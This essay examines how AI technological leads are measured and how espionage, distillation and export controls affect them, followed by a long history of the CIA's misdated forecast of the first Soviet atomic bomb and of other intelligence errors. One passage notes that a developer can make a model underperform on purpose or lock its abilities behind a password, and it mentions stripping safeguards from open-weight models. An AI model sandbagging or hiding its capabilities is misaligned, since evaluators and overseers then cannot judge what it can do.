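# How reliable are assumed technological leads in AI competition, and what does espionage do to them?

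## What is a technological lead, and what decisions depend on it?

A technological lead is how far one state or firm is ahead of a rival in a given technology. Governments and companies plan around these leads. A state that thinks its rival is five years from a new weapon will spend and negotiate differently from one that expects the weapon next spring. In artificial intelligence, most of the debate is about the United States' lead over China. American companies train the most advanced models, which set the frontier, the best performance any system has reached by a given date. But a lead has to be measured against a specific rival, because an American developer could be comfortably ahead of every Chinese laboratory and barely ahead of another American company. A plan that is safe given its lead over the Chinese laboratories could fail against the American competitor.

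### Time, performance and resources

A technological lead can be measured as the time between the leader and the follower reaching the same level, or as the gap between their scores on the same date. It can also be measured by the inputs to AI systems, chiefly chips, skilled staff and money. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that a government relying on an American lead would need to know all of these, as well as how likely Chinese developers are to obtain American models through spying or open release. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI and regards racing for a lead as highly dangerous.

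When both sides improve steadily and at the same rate, the gap in their scores equals that rate multiplied by the lag. Suppose the frontier rises by 12 points a year on some test, and the follower travels the same path eight months later. The gap is then 8 points. At 24 points a year, the gap is 16 points, although the follower is still eight months behind. This relationship breaks down near the top of a test. A leader with 98 points out of 100 can gain at most two more, so the gap closes as the follower improves, even though the lag on harder work may not have changed.

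People who say a country is "six months ahead" often don't make clear whether they mean a lag already observed or a forecast. We can observe a lag only for a level that the follower has already reached. If a Chinese model this summer matched an American model from last winter, the lag was six months. How long China will need to match today's frontier is a forecast, and it depends on whether China's progress is speeding up or slowing down.

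A technological lead can be much larger when measured by resources than by model scores. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports figures from Stanford's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Yet the United States had roughly ten times China's AI computing capacity, and it attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion.

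Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, is right that a tenfold advantage in computing had not produced a lasting lead on these tests. But the tests are too limited to support his broader conclusion that leads in AI do not last. A gap of 0.3 points is about what one would expect on an exam that both sides have nearly mastered, and Arena votes record which answer people prefer, which is not quite the same as which model is more capable.

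Having a capability also differs from producing it at scale and from using it in the field. A country that has tested one atomic device does not yet have an arsenal, and an arsenal is of little use without aircraft or missiles to carry it. For AI, the corresponding steps are training a model, finding enough chips to run it for millions of users, and getting firms, ministries and armed forces to work with it. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, separates "intelligence" (who has the most capable models) from domestic adoption and global distribution, and adds political resilience as a fourth front. Anthropic accepts that China could make up for somewhat weaker models by adopting them faster. It also claims that a state could field a new military capability, such as the coordination of drone swarms, within weeks of a model acquiring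 it. These two claims are in slight tension. Perhaps armies and hackers can adopt a model in weeks while a whole economy takes years, in which case a few months' lead would matter much more in cyber operations than in manufacturing.

### Actual, estimated and assumed leads

Nobody can observe the actual lead directly, so analysts infer an estimated lead from the available evidence. When a government officially judges what a rival can do now or will be able to do by some date, the result is called an intelligence estimate. The assumed lead is the one that decision-makers believe they have and plan on, whether or not it exists. It may differ from the estimate, and some assumed leads aren't based on any estimate. For example, a speaker may turn a range of six to eighteen months into "a year", or a plan may rely on an estimate that was sound when it was written but that the rival's progress has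 since made out of date.

A rival's capabilities are hard to estimate even when its model can be tested. Barnett and Scher point out that a developer can make a model underperform on purpose or lock its full ability behind a password, and that nobody has a general method for finding the limit of what a model can do. A rival may also keep its best model to itself. They therefore also propose tracking chips and data centres, intercepting communications, recruiting spies, and noticing when well-known researchers stop publishing.

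### Two uses of espionage

Spying to learn how far a rival has progressed improves the estimate of the lead but does not change the actual lead. Technology theft, which means obtaining a rival's designs, data or know-how by spying, shortens the actual lead. Theft is worse if the victim does not notice it, because the assumed lead then stays the same. Planners might still count on twelve months when theft has cut the lead to three.

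The two can overlap. Barnett and Scher suggest that a government might gain access to foreign models, possibly by espionage, to test them. Anyone who takes a copy for testing can also run it for other purposes. Secrecy measures that keep out thieves will also keep out the rival's analysts, who may then assume the worst.

A spy would most want an AI company's model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a finished model. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without paying to train it. A thief could not learn from the weights alone how to train the next model, which is why Barnett and Scher treat the security of "algorithmic secrets", the methods behind the training, as a separate problem.

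Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. By releasing them, the developer gives up whatever lead the model itself provided, at least over anyone with the hardware to run it, and users can remove the model's safeguards. Chinese laboratories have often released strong models this way, although Anthropic observed in May 2026 that they seemed to be moving towards keeping their best ones private.

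Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. Distillation is adversarial when someone violates the provider's terms and uses deception to do it, for instance through thousands of fraudulent accounts. The copier gets a model that imitates the original's behaviour without obtaining its weights. Anthropic calls this industrial espionage, but it also asks Congress to clarify that the practice is illegal, so the law was evidently unsettled.

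### What rests on the estimates

American export controls on chips are the most direct attempt to preserve a lead. The last three administrations have restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and the Commerce Department tightened the rules again in December 2024. Because the controls act on resources, their value depends on how many chips reach China anyway and on how quickly a shortage leads to weaker models, which Barnett and Scher list as an open question. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to extend the law, which covered the sale of chips, to their remote use in data centres abroad. The Senate had not passed the bill by May.

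Abiri doubts that the controls can preserve a lasting advantage. He cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which the affected firms spent more on research and filed more patents. This is better evidence of the firms' effort than of how many good chips they could deliver.

Calls to "win the race" rely on a lead more loosely. In January 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14179 made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The next month Vice President Vance warned a summit in Paris that too much regulation could kill the industry. In May a Senate committee held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race", and the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which did not become law. Its supporters said that without it the United States would lose to China.

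Abiri identifies three premises behind this rhetoric: that a burst of speed produces a durable lead, that regulation slows developers enough to matter, and that arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. If the first is false, the country gives up safety rules for an advantage that soon disappears. But these speeches may not rest on any particular estimate of the lead, because a speaker can call for speed either to keep China from closing a narrow lead or to make a wide one permanent.

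Anthropic's *2028* put the American lead in model intelligence at "at least several months" in May 2026, though it called such estimates necessarily uncertain. It argued that policy could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the first of its two scenarios for 2028, the United States tightens chip controls, obstructs distillation and speeds up adoption, so China does not match the capabilities of that year's American models until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the United States leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls. Chinese models are then only a few months behind, and China gains ground by using them widely at home and selling cheap systems abroad.

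Anthropic has an interest in making this case, because the measures would hold back its Chinese competitors and help sell American models overseas. The case rests on one causal claim, that Chinese laboratories have stayed close because of smuggled chips, rented foreign data centres and distillation. On that view, these channels hide the effect of a real American computing lead, and closing them would reveal it. The computing lead is certainly large: according to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce just 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026. But Anthropic also describes the Chinese laboratories' staff as world-class, and the more their progress owes to their own work, the less there is to gain from closing the channels.

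The same company has written a lead into its own safety rules. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require it to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. One executive justified the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, records a second justification, which is that the company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold because doing so triggered burdensome requirements.

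An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the condition that replaced the pledge. It applies when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and also has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". The threshold for "highly capable" is roughly a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI doubling the pace of AI progress. If both requirements are met, Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

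The appendix does not define "significant" or "soon" in months. The condition depends on what Anthropic believes, so the lead is an assumed one. The duty to delay begins only with clear evidence but ends once the company stops believing in its lead, so doubt counts against delay. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the condition holds. The clause commits it to wait for safety while it is ahead of everyone, but it also keeps the option of pausing in other circumstances.

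*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve its alignment work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called the delay very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay would mean giving up half of Anthropic's lead, partly to make the rest harder to steal.

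People who want to slow AI development disagree about whether the American lead over China gives them enough time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei as arguing that the lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions, and agrees with him. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is nowhere near that long, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. The two sides could accept the same estimate of the lead and still disagree about whether it is enough, because they differ on how much time the safety work needs.

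A planner who overestimates a lead may neglect security and react slowly, believing there is still time, while one who underestimates it may race needlessly. The Manhattan Project began partly from fear that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but Germany turned out to be far from having one. Anthropic warns that developers who feel a rival close behind may release models without prudent testing. They will feel that pressure whether or not the rival is actually close. Under Anthropic's own lead condition, overestimating its lead would make the company wait while a less careful competitor caught up, and underestimating it would make the company skip a delay that it had time for.

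## Why did the United States misdate the first Soviet atomic bomb?

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union became the second country to test one four years and six weeks later, on 29 August 1949, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. American intelligence had given mid-1953 as the most probable date, so the government was planning on a lead about twice as long as the real one. Many of the estimates are now declassified, along with the recollections of an analyst who helped write them, and they show fairly precisely why the predicted date was years too late.

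### The forecasts

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bomb, expected the Soviet Union to need 20 years to build its own. According to Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, Groves drew his confidence from the companies that had built his plants. In May 1945 an official of the chemical company DuPont told him that Soviet mechanics at an ammonia plant in Moscow had "allowed machinery to pound itself to death". On 1 June four executives gave a government committee their views, and the times they mentioned were much shorter than 20 years. James Rafferty of Union Carbide estimated that the Soviets would need at least ten years to copy the gas diffusion plant, which separated the rare form of uranium used in one type of bomb. Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president, assumed that they already had the basic plans and estimated that they would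 need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford, where reactors made plutonium for the other type.

Carpenter's estimate was the closest. The Soviets, helped by spies inside the American project, tested a plutonium bomb four years and three months after he spoke. Groves heard the same testimony and became more confident in his own estimate of 20 years. In 1948 he told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets would need at least a decade even if the United States had sent them complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered.

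The official forecasts came mainly from the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates and, later, from a committee of six agencies. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, follows them from a single paragraph in October 1946 to a report dated 24 August 1949, five days before the test.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | First Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Groves | about 1965 |
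| October 1946 | Office of Reports and Estimates | between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | American nuclear analysts | January 1950 at the earliest |
| December 1947 | CIA | doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | CIA | mid-1950 "remotely possible", mid-1953 most probable |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | by January 1951 |
| July 1949 | Committee of six American agencies | mid-1950 at the earliest, mid-1953 most probable |

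Steury observes that further analysis made the American estimate more precise but less accurate. The analysts did warn their readers, calling any ten-year projection "at best educated guesswork" in 1946. In the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), the agency's director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, gave President Truman a most probable date, even though he told him that nobody could determine how far the project had got and that his analysts had to rely on American, British and Canadian experience to project their information forward.

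Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the documents for the National Security Archive, found that the Office of Reports and Estimates repeated that date on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test. The day before, the Air Force's detection office had written up its evidence that the Soviets had exploded a bomb.

### The American timetable

The analysts knew very little about the Soviet programme, so they estimated its timing from the American one. American scientists had started their first small reactor in December 1942 and tested a bomb 31 months later. In June 1947 the analysts judged that the Soviets had at best a pilot reactor of the same kind. Adding 31 months gave January 1950, which they called the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb.

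Houghton blames Groves's mistake on mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will take the same path as oneself at the same pace. Steury likewise argues that American experience was not a valid timeline for the Soviet programme. Yet the American timeline of 31 months from first reactor to first test worked well for estimating the earliest date. The first Soviet reactor started on Christmas Day 1946, and 31 months later is late July 1949, about five weeks before the Soviet test. The analysts had nearly the right interval, but by 1949 they thought the pilot reactor had started in mid- to late 1947, which is enough to explain why their earliest date was mid-1950. Some of the agreement between the two timelines may be luck, since the Soviets had much poorer uranium ore than the Americans but also had spies, a published official account of the American project and the knowledge that a bomb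 could work.

The analysts then added three more years to reach a most probable date, which is harder to explain. Steury attributes the extra years to their beliefs that the Soviets were short of uranium and that export controls were holding them back.

Analysts had some reason to expect the Soviets to have trouble obtaining and processing uranium. The United States had a near-monopoly of ore containing 50% uranium or more, while the Soviets often had to use ore with 1 or 2%. The Americans and British had bought up supplies elsewhere, and from April 1946 they restricted exports of equipment that might help process uranium. But the analysts based their estimates of the total Soviet supply on prewar geological surveys. By 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals, and Western intelligence had no direct evidence of them.

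In the summer of 1948 the CIA learned that it had underestimated Soviet uranium reserves. It raised its forecast of how many bombs the Soviets could make but did not change the expected date of the first one. This was sensible, because a shortage of ore limits the size of an arsenal more than it delays the first weapon. But the same reasoning undermines the case for 1953 as the date of the first bomb. In June 1947 analysts estimated that the Soviets already had 514 tons of uranium oxide. Two large reactors of the American type needed about 200 tons of uranium to start up. By these figures, the Soviets had enough for a first bomb if they could turn the oxide into pure metal, and evidence from Germany suggested that they could.

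### The calcium from Bitterfeld

In December 1946 a chemical engineer from the large Bitterfeld works in the Soviet zone of Germany reported that his plant had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for the Soviet Union. Henry Lowenhaupt, one of the American analysts who received the report, recalled in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that he and his colleagues saw its importance at once, because German scientists had used calcium during the war to make uranium metal. By mid-January they knew that the Soviets wanted 30 tons a month, distilled to a very high purity, which was enough to produce about 60 tons of uranium metal. American firms made three to five tons of calcium a year for non-atomic uses.

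A source inside the works then supplied shipping papers for three rail cars of calcium bound for Elektrostal, a town near Moscow. The analysts already knew from intercepted letters and a defector that Nikolaus Riehl, a German specialist in uranium metal, was working there. Lowenhaupt wrote in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* that the papers proved Elektrostal had a uranium factory, and that the Soviets were at least trying to build a large plutonium reactor.

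The analysts mistakenly trusted their ore figures over the calcium evidence. In June 1947 they inferred from the calcium that the Soviets were building two large reactors, but then objected that the known uranium reserves could not support them. They did not consider that their estimate of the reserves might be wrong, which Lowenhaupt called "hubris". The figures still conflicted in mid-1949, when the Soviets had enough distilled calcium for some 1,500 tons of uranium metal but the analysts' ore figures implied that 850 tons was probable. The analysts settled on one large reactor as a working assumption.

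The nuclear analysts knew about the calcium deliveries from Bitterfeld and still expected a Soviet bomb in 1953. They had a government laboratory test samples of the calcium and asked Union Carbide to check the production process. They and the British also prepared to sabotage the Soviet reactors by adding boron, which absorbs neutrons, to the calcium. Steury finds it incredible that the Office of Reports and Estimates paid so little attention to Bitterfeld, and Burr writes that it failed to consider the evidence. These criticisms may apply to the office's generalists, but not to the nuclear analysts.

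In any case, tonnage was better evidence of the programme's size than of its timing. The purity specifications held a clue to the date. In November 1946 the Soviets sent Bitterfeld impurity limits derived from theory, and in February 1947 they sent more realistic ones. Their first reactor had started in between, and Lowenhaupt later concluded that this was why the specifications changed. At the time, he and his colleagues attributed the change to measurements on a partial mock-up of a reactor. If they had guessed correctly, their own timeline would have put the first bomb in the summer of 1949.

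The analysts also missed a related clue about the type of reactor. A plutonium reactor of that period needed either heavy water or very pure graphite to slow its neutrons. Graphite reactors tolerate fewer impurities in the uranium, so the strict specifications pointed towards graphite. Mirror-imaging led the analysts to overlook this. The Americans had used their purest uranium in both types, and the analysts assumed the Soviets might do likewise.

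A State Department note by Gordon Arneson on the estimate of 1 July 1949 shows the consequences. Arneson reported definite proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme but not even low-grade rumours of suitable graphite. If the Soviets were relying on heavy water alone, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. He also reported evidence that they had finished a chemical plant that looked designed to extract plutonium. He suggested that analysts might have misread the evidence, or that the Soviets had built the plant before they had anything to extract, as the Americans had during the war. The Soviets had chosen graphite because it was quicker, as the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* recounts from a Russian history. They tested a plutonium bomb eight weeks after the estimate.

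### How the Air Force detected the test

In September 1947, when nobody expected a Soviet test for years, General Dwight Eisenhower, then Army chief of staff, ordered the air forces to set up a system for detecting foreign atomic explosions. Lowenhaupt credits early intelligence about the German scientists with encouraging the effort. American tests in the Pacific in the spring of 1948 showed that aircraft could collect bomb debris on paper filters. Winds would carry debris from a Soviet explosion east over the Pacific, so weather planes flew regular routes there with filters attached.

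*The Detection of Joe 1*, an article for the CIA's internal journal, describes what happened next. Doyle Northrup, who wrote it with Rock, had been technical director of the Air Force detection office. On 3 September 1949 a plane flying from Japan to Alaska brought back a filter that registered 85 counts a minute on a radiation counter, above the alert threshold of 50. All 111 earlier alerts had had natural causes, and a chart from a recent intelligence briefing gave 1953 as the most likely year for a Soviet test. The staff found it hard to believe that the filter held bomb debris, but they sent up more planes. By 16 September, 92 special flights had collected more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of them above 1,000 counts a minute.

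The fission products in the debris decay at different known rates, so chemists could work out its age from their proportions. Tracerlab, a private contractor, dated the explosion to the last days of August. Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, analysed a sample independently, while the British flew their own planes and the US Navy examined rainwater. A panel that included Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos, endorsed the findings, and Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. Analysts later used faint acoustic signals to determine the place and time more precisely.

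Detecting an achievement is easier than predicting one because the event has left traces. The debris drifted out of Soviet territory, and several laboratories could test it until they agreed. To predict the bomb, analysts had to date a reactor they had not seen and then guess how quickly people working in secret would solve the remaining problems. But detection came too late to serve as a warning because the lead was already gone.

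Detection also depended on money, and confidence in the lead made the money harder to get. A Defense Department research board cut the detection office's first request from $30 million to $6 million. In mid-September, while analysis of the debris was still under way, the board ordered a halt to spending. The office had to persuade the board's chairman to reverse the order.

### Disorganisation, contempt or neglect of espionage?

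Historians disagree about the deeper cause. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, stresses how intelligence was organised. During the war Groves had a centralised intelligence service that correctly found the German bomb project to be far behind. After 1945 the government broke it up and divided its work among several agencies, whose leaders assumed they had years to rebuild. Steury offers some support for this explanation. None of the roughly 80 estimates that the Office of Reports and Estimates wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb. An official inquiry in early 1949 also criticised the office for poor coordination in scientific intelligence.

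This explains why the collection was patchy, but it explains the estimate of 1953 less well. Several of Groves's analysts had moved to the CIA together, and by 1949 six agencies were pooling their information to prepare a joint estimate, yet they agreed on the wrong date. The British committee also relied mainly on the supposed shortage of uranium, so a better organised American service might well have made the same error. The comparison with Germany is also not quite fair, because Groves's men followed the Allied armies into Europe and found the German scientists' papers, which nobody could do in the Urals.

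Houghton also describes a widespread contempt for Soviet science, industry and the Soviet system. There is plenty of evidence that top officials shared it. Truman, for example, thought the Soviets would never match the American achievement, and in 1949 he wondered how "those Asiatics" had managed it. Anyone who doubted Soviet physics could have checked the published research. Time's *Science* column later reported that two researchers at RAND, the Air Force's research contractor, had found from papers published in 1939 and 1940 that Soviet nuclear physics was then as advanced as any country's. Contempt seems a good explanation of Groves's 20-year estimate. It explains the CIA analysts' forecast less well, because they took the programme seriously enough to plan sabotage and based their forecast on ore and reactors. Perhaps contempt made them readier to believe that the Soviets were struggling.

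The neglect of espionage is the best documented of the three failings. Steury notes that the CIA did not believe the Soviets had gained anything from spying on the Manhattan Project. It still held this view in July 1950, after the British had arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed secrets from inside the project. But this neglect can explain only part of the error. Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it, they would have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951, still roughly two to three years before the date the CIA considered most probable.

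So the false uranium figures, and the analysts' refusal to revise them when the calcium evidence contradicted them, explain more of the gap than any of these other factors. Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, took much the same view. On 29 September 1949, within a month of the test, he complained to Hillenkoetter of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence", by which he meant estimates of uranium supply based on prewar geology.

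### What officials said afterwards

Hillenkoetter defended the CIA before Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy on 17 October. He described "an error of a few months" and said, "I don't think we were taken by surprise." He was measuring from mid-1950, the date his agency had called remotely possible. The chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, read out the estimate that gave mid-1953 as most probable, which made the error almost four years. Another senator called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Representative Chet Holifield was more forgiving, saying one could not order intelligence out of Russia like groceries. Hillenkoetter also set up a panel to find out what had gone wrong. According to Lowenhaupt, this panel, too, was meant to explain why the earliest estimated date had been mid-1950.

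The government disbanded the Office of Reports and Estimates in late 1950, partly because of this failure and partly because the office had also failed to foresee the Korean War. Two Soviet defectors, one in 1949 and one in 1950, told American intelligence much more about the programme's personnel and supplies. Lowenhaupt thought the 1948 and 1949 estimates of the programme's scale had not been too bad. The analysts had allowed for one 250-megawatt reactor and perhaps a second in the long run. The Soviets began with one 100-megawatt reactor and had perhaps 700 or 800 megawatts in total by the mid-1950s.

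American intelligence still struggled to date Soviet progress after the first test. In October 1949 Air Force intelligence judged that the Soviets could already bomb the north-western United States, but the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951. They tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb, and the timing shocked Washington again. Lowenhaupt and his colleagues did not learn until 1956 that the first Soviet plutonium reactor had used graphite.

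## Do intelligence estimates tend to underrate or overrate rivals?

The best-known estimates of rivals' weapons have been wrong in both directions, often by a wide margin. American analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb almost four years later than it came. In 1958 they made the opposite mistake, estimating that the Soviet Union could field hundreds of long-range missiles within three or four years, when it was about to build only a handful.

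| Case | Forecast or belief | Outcome | Direction | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | 1942: Germany might be up to a year ahead | No working reactor by the surrender in May 1945 | Over | From a year ahead to more than two years behind |
| Bomber gap | 1956: up to 800 Soviet heavy bombers by mid-1960 | Fewer than 200 | Over | At least fourfold |
| Sputnik | March 1957: a Soviet satellite possible that year | Launched 4 October 1957 | Correct | None |
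| Missile gap | August 1958: 500 Soviet missiles possible in 1961 or 1962 | Four operational launchers in autumn 1961, some dozens by late 1962 | Over | About tenfold or more |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1970s and 1980s: suspected breaches of the treaty ban | A secret programme employing tens of thousands | Under | Scale unknown for about 15 years |
| Iraqi nuclear programme | 1990: no bomb before the late 1990s | Perhaps one to three years from a bomb when war began in 1991 | Under | Several years |
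| Indian nuclear tests | 1998: no warning | Tests on 11 and 13 May | Under | Complete surprise |
| Iraqi weapons | October 2002: active programmes, a nuclear weapon likely within the decade | No nuclear programme since 1991 and no stockpiles | Over | The whole programme |

In the bomber and missile cases, analysts had seen a real weapon and assumed that the Soviets would produce it much faster than they did. The large underestimates mostly concern programmes that governments had hidden. The same analysts could therefore overrate and underrate a rival at the same time. In the 1970s and 1980s the CIA overestimated how quickly the Soviets were modernising their missiles but knew little about their enormous germ-weapons programme. It understood that programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

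### The missile gap

An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, could carry a nuclear warhead from the Soviet Union to the United States in about half an hour. In August 1957 the Soviets announced that they had tested one, and in October they used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The rocket evidently worked, but American analysts had to guess how many the Soviets would build.

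In an August 1958 National Intelligence Estimate, US intelligence agencies jointly judged that the Soviets could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961, or in 1962 at the latest. The United States planned to have far fewer by then, and politicians began to speak of a "missile gap".

This was an estimate of what Soviet factories could produce if the leadership gave missiles priority, which it chose not to do. The first Soviet ICBM, the R-7, needed a huge launch pad and hours of preparation, and it could not stay fuelled for long. So the Soviets deployed a few and waited for a better missile.

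Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the Americans' mistake. In 1959 he boasted that a single factory had turned out 250 missiles in a year, and he liked to say that the Soviet Union was producing them like sausages. His son Sergei later recalled asking how he could say this when the country had only two or three, and Khrushchev replied that the important thing was for the Americans to believe it.

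The US Air Force had its own reasons to believe him. It operated the American bombers and land-based missiles, and a large Soviet force would have justified buying more of both. By 1960 the agencies could no longer agree on a number, and the Air Force's projection was several times higher than that of the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money. But the CIA had no missiles to buy, and its projections were also far too high. The agencies' institutional interests explain their disagreement better than they explain why nearly all of them were wrong. The lack of evidence seems enough to explain that error.

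American U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956, and their photographs of airfields soon discredited claims of a bomber gap. They didn't settle whether there was a missile gap, because they covered only part of the country. Air Force officers argued, roughly, that finding no missiles in the photographed areas didn't rule out missiles elsewhere, especially if the Soviets knew where the planes had been. The flights stopped after the Soviets shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960.

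In August 1960 the secret Corona satellite programme returned its first capsule of film, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. Analysts knew from pictures of the test range what a launch site for the R-7 missile looked like, and they could search along the railways because such a large missile had to travel by rail. As coverage grew, not finding launch sites became strong evidence that there were few. The official estimate was still 50 to 100 launchers in June 1961. In September the analysts cut it to between 10 and 25 and expected no marked increase in the following months, though the Air Force still dissented. The Soviet Union actually had four launchers at Plesetsk in northern Russia, plus pads at the test range.

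John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead over the United States. In October 1961 his administration announced that the United States was well ahead. It had been ahead throughout the controversy.

### Capability and timing

Sputnik is the opposite case, a good estimate that most people remember as a failure. In December 1955 the agencies judged that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. A month later the CIA's scientific office thought the Soviets could do it in late 1956 or early 1957 if they spared no effort, and in March 1957 the agencies judged in a new National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviets could do it that year. President Eisenhower received these warnings, but he cared more about the science and about protecting the military missile programme than about being first, and had approved Vanguard, a satellite project that would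 be ready a year later than a rival Army proposal.

The launch still shocked the public, and newspapers accused the CIA of giving no warning. Most members of Congress had heard nothing of the forecasts. But in 1958 the CIA's own reviewers acknowledged that the estimate had concerned what the Soviets could do, and that "we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite". In July 1957 Allen Dulles, the agency's director, had written that the evidence was too thin even to give a probable date. Four days before the launch, a CIA report gave the impression that it was not imminent.

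Intelligence officers distinguish strategic warning, which is knowledge that a threat is developing, from tactical warning, which is knowledge that a specific event is about to happen. Strategic warning is enough for a planner who wants to know roughly how long a lead will last, but acting just before the lead disappears requires tactical warning, which is much harder to get.

*Separating isotope facts from fallacies* (Bollfrass, 2021) uses archives to trace American, British and West German assessments of India's nuclear programme. In 1969 British intelligence promised ministers six months' notice of an Indian test in the atmosphere and more for a full-scale underground test, though it acknowledged that India could stage a demonstration with little notice. In August 1972 the Americans put the chance of a test within several years at roughly even, and correctly predicted that India would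 call it peaceful. Their attention then drifted, and when India exploded its device in May 1974, neither American nor British agencies had given any warning. The American post-mortem found that those responsible for collecting intelligence had each assumed that "the other guy" would produce the hard evidence.

In 1995 American satellites detected preparations for a nuclear test at the Indian test site. American diplomats confronted Indian officials with the evidence, and India called off the test. But the confrontation showed the Indians what the satellites could detect. In 1998 they worked largely at night and returned equipment to its usual place before the satellites passed. The CIA learned of the first tests from the prime minister's announcement.

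### What happens when scholars count all the cases

These episodes are a biased sample, because nobody holds an inquiry when analysts correctly judge that a country will not build a bomb. Agencies could measure their accuracy by scoring their own forecasts, but Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013) point out that American intelligence agencies had never done so systematically. They graded the quality of the drafting and held post-mortems on prominent errors, neither of which shows how often estimates are wrong overall. Several scholars have tried to count the errors in estimates about nuclear weapons, many of which are now public, and they disagree about whether those estimates more often overrate or underrate rivals.

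The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount studied 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons, first in a conference paper, *Misunderestimation* (2006), and later in its published version, *Misestimation*. They compared American intelligence on each programme with its actual progress. Overestimates were much more common than either underestimates or correct estimates. Koch's *Weapons grade*, a 2010 magazine profile of Montgomery, reports that nine of the 16 programmes were overestimated, including those of Libya, North Korea and Iran.

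Montgomery and Mount also tested policy, culture, organisation and institutions as explanations, and found that policy mattered most. In Montgomery's account, American estimates of North Korea grew more ominous in the early 2000s just as relations worsened, and he doubted the claim that North Korea was enriching uranium with centrifuges on any serious scale. In November 2010, however, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a new hall that, according to its engineers, held 2,000 centrifuges. The discovery shows that researchers may have to revise how they code estimates of a secret programme, though it does not prove that the warnings of 2002 were accurate.

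The method has other limits. Nine of the 25 states are missing from the study, and a single verdict per country has to cover estimates that may have changed over decades. In October 1964 American analysts thought India could have about a dozen weapons by 1970, roughly twenty years too early, but eight years later they were failing to watch for its first test. That record is hard to classify as either an overestimate or an underestimate. The sample also consists only of states that supposedly sought the bomb, so it leaves out cases where analysts correctly recognised that a country had no such ambition or raised a false alarm about one that didn't.

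Miller (2021) used a broader sample of nearly 200 American judgments, made between 1957 and 1966, about whether particular countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Close to 80% were correct, but accuracy rose sharply in the early years. The *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* reports that 39% were correct in 1957, 56% in 1958 and 92% in 1960. The rate was still above 80% in the two later years for which Miller gives a figure. Most of the early errors were false alarms about friendly countries such as Canada, Sweden and West Germany.

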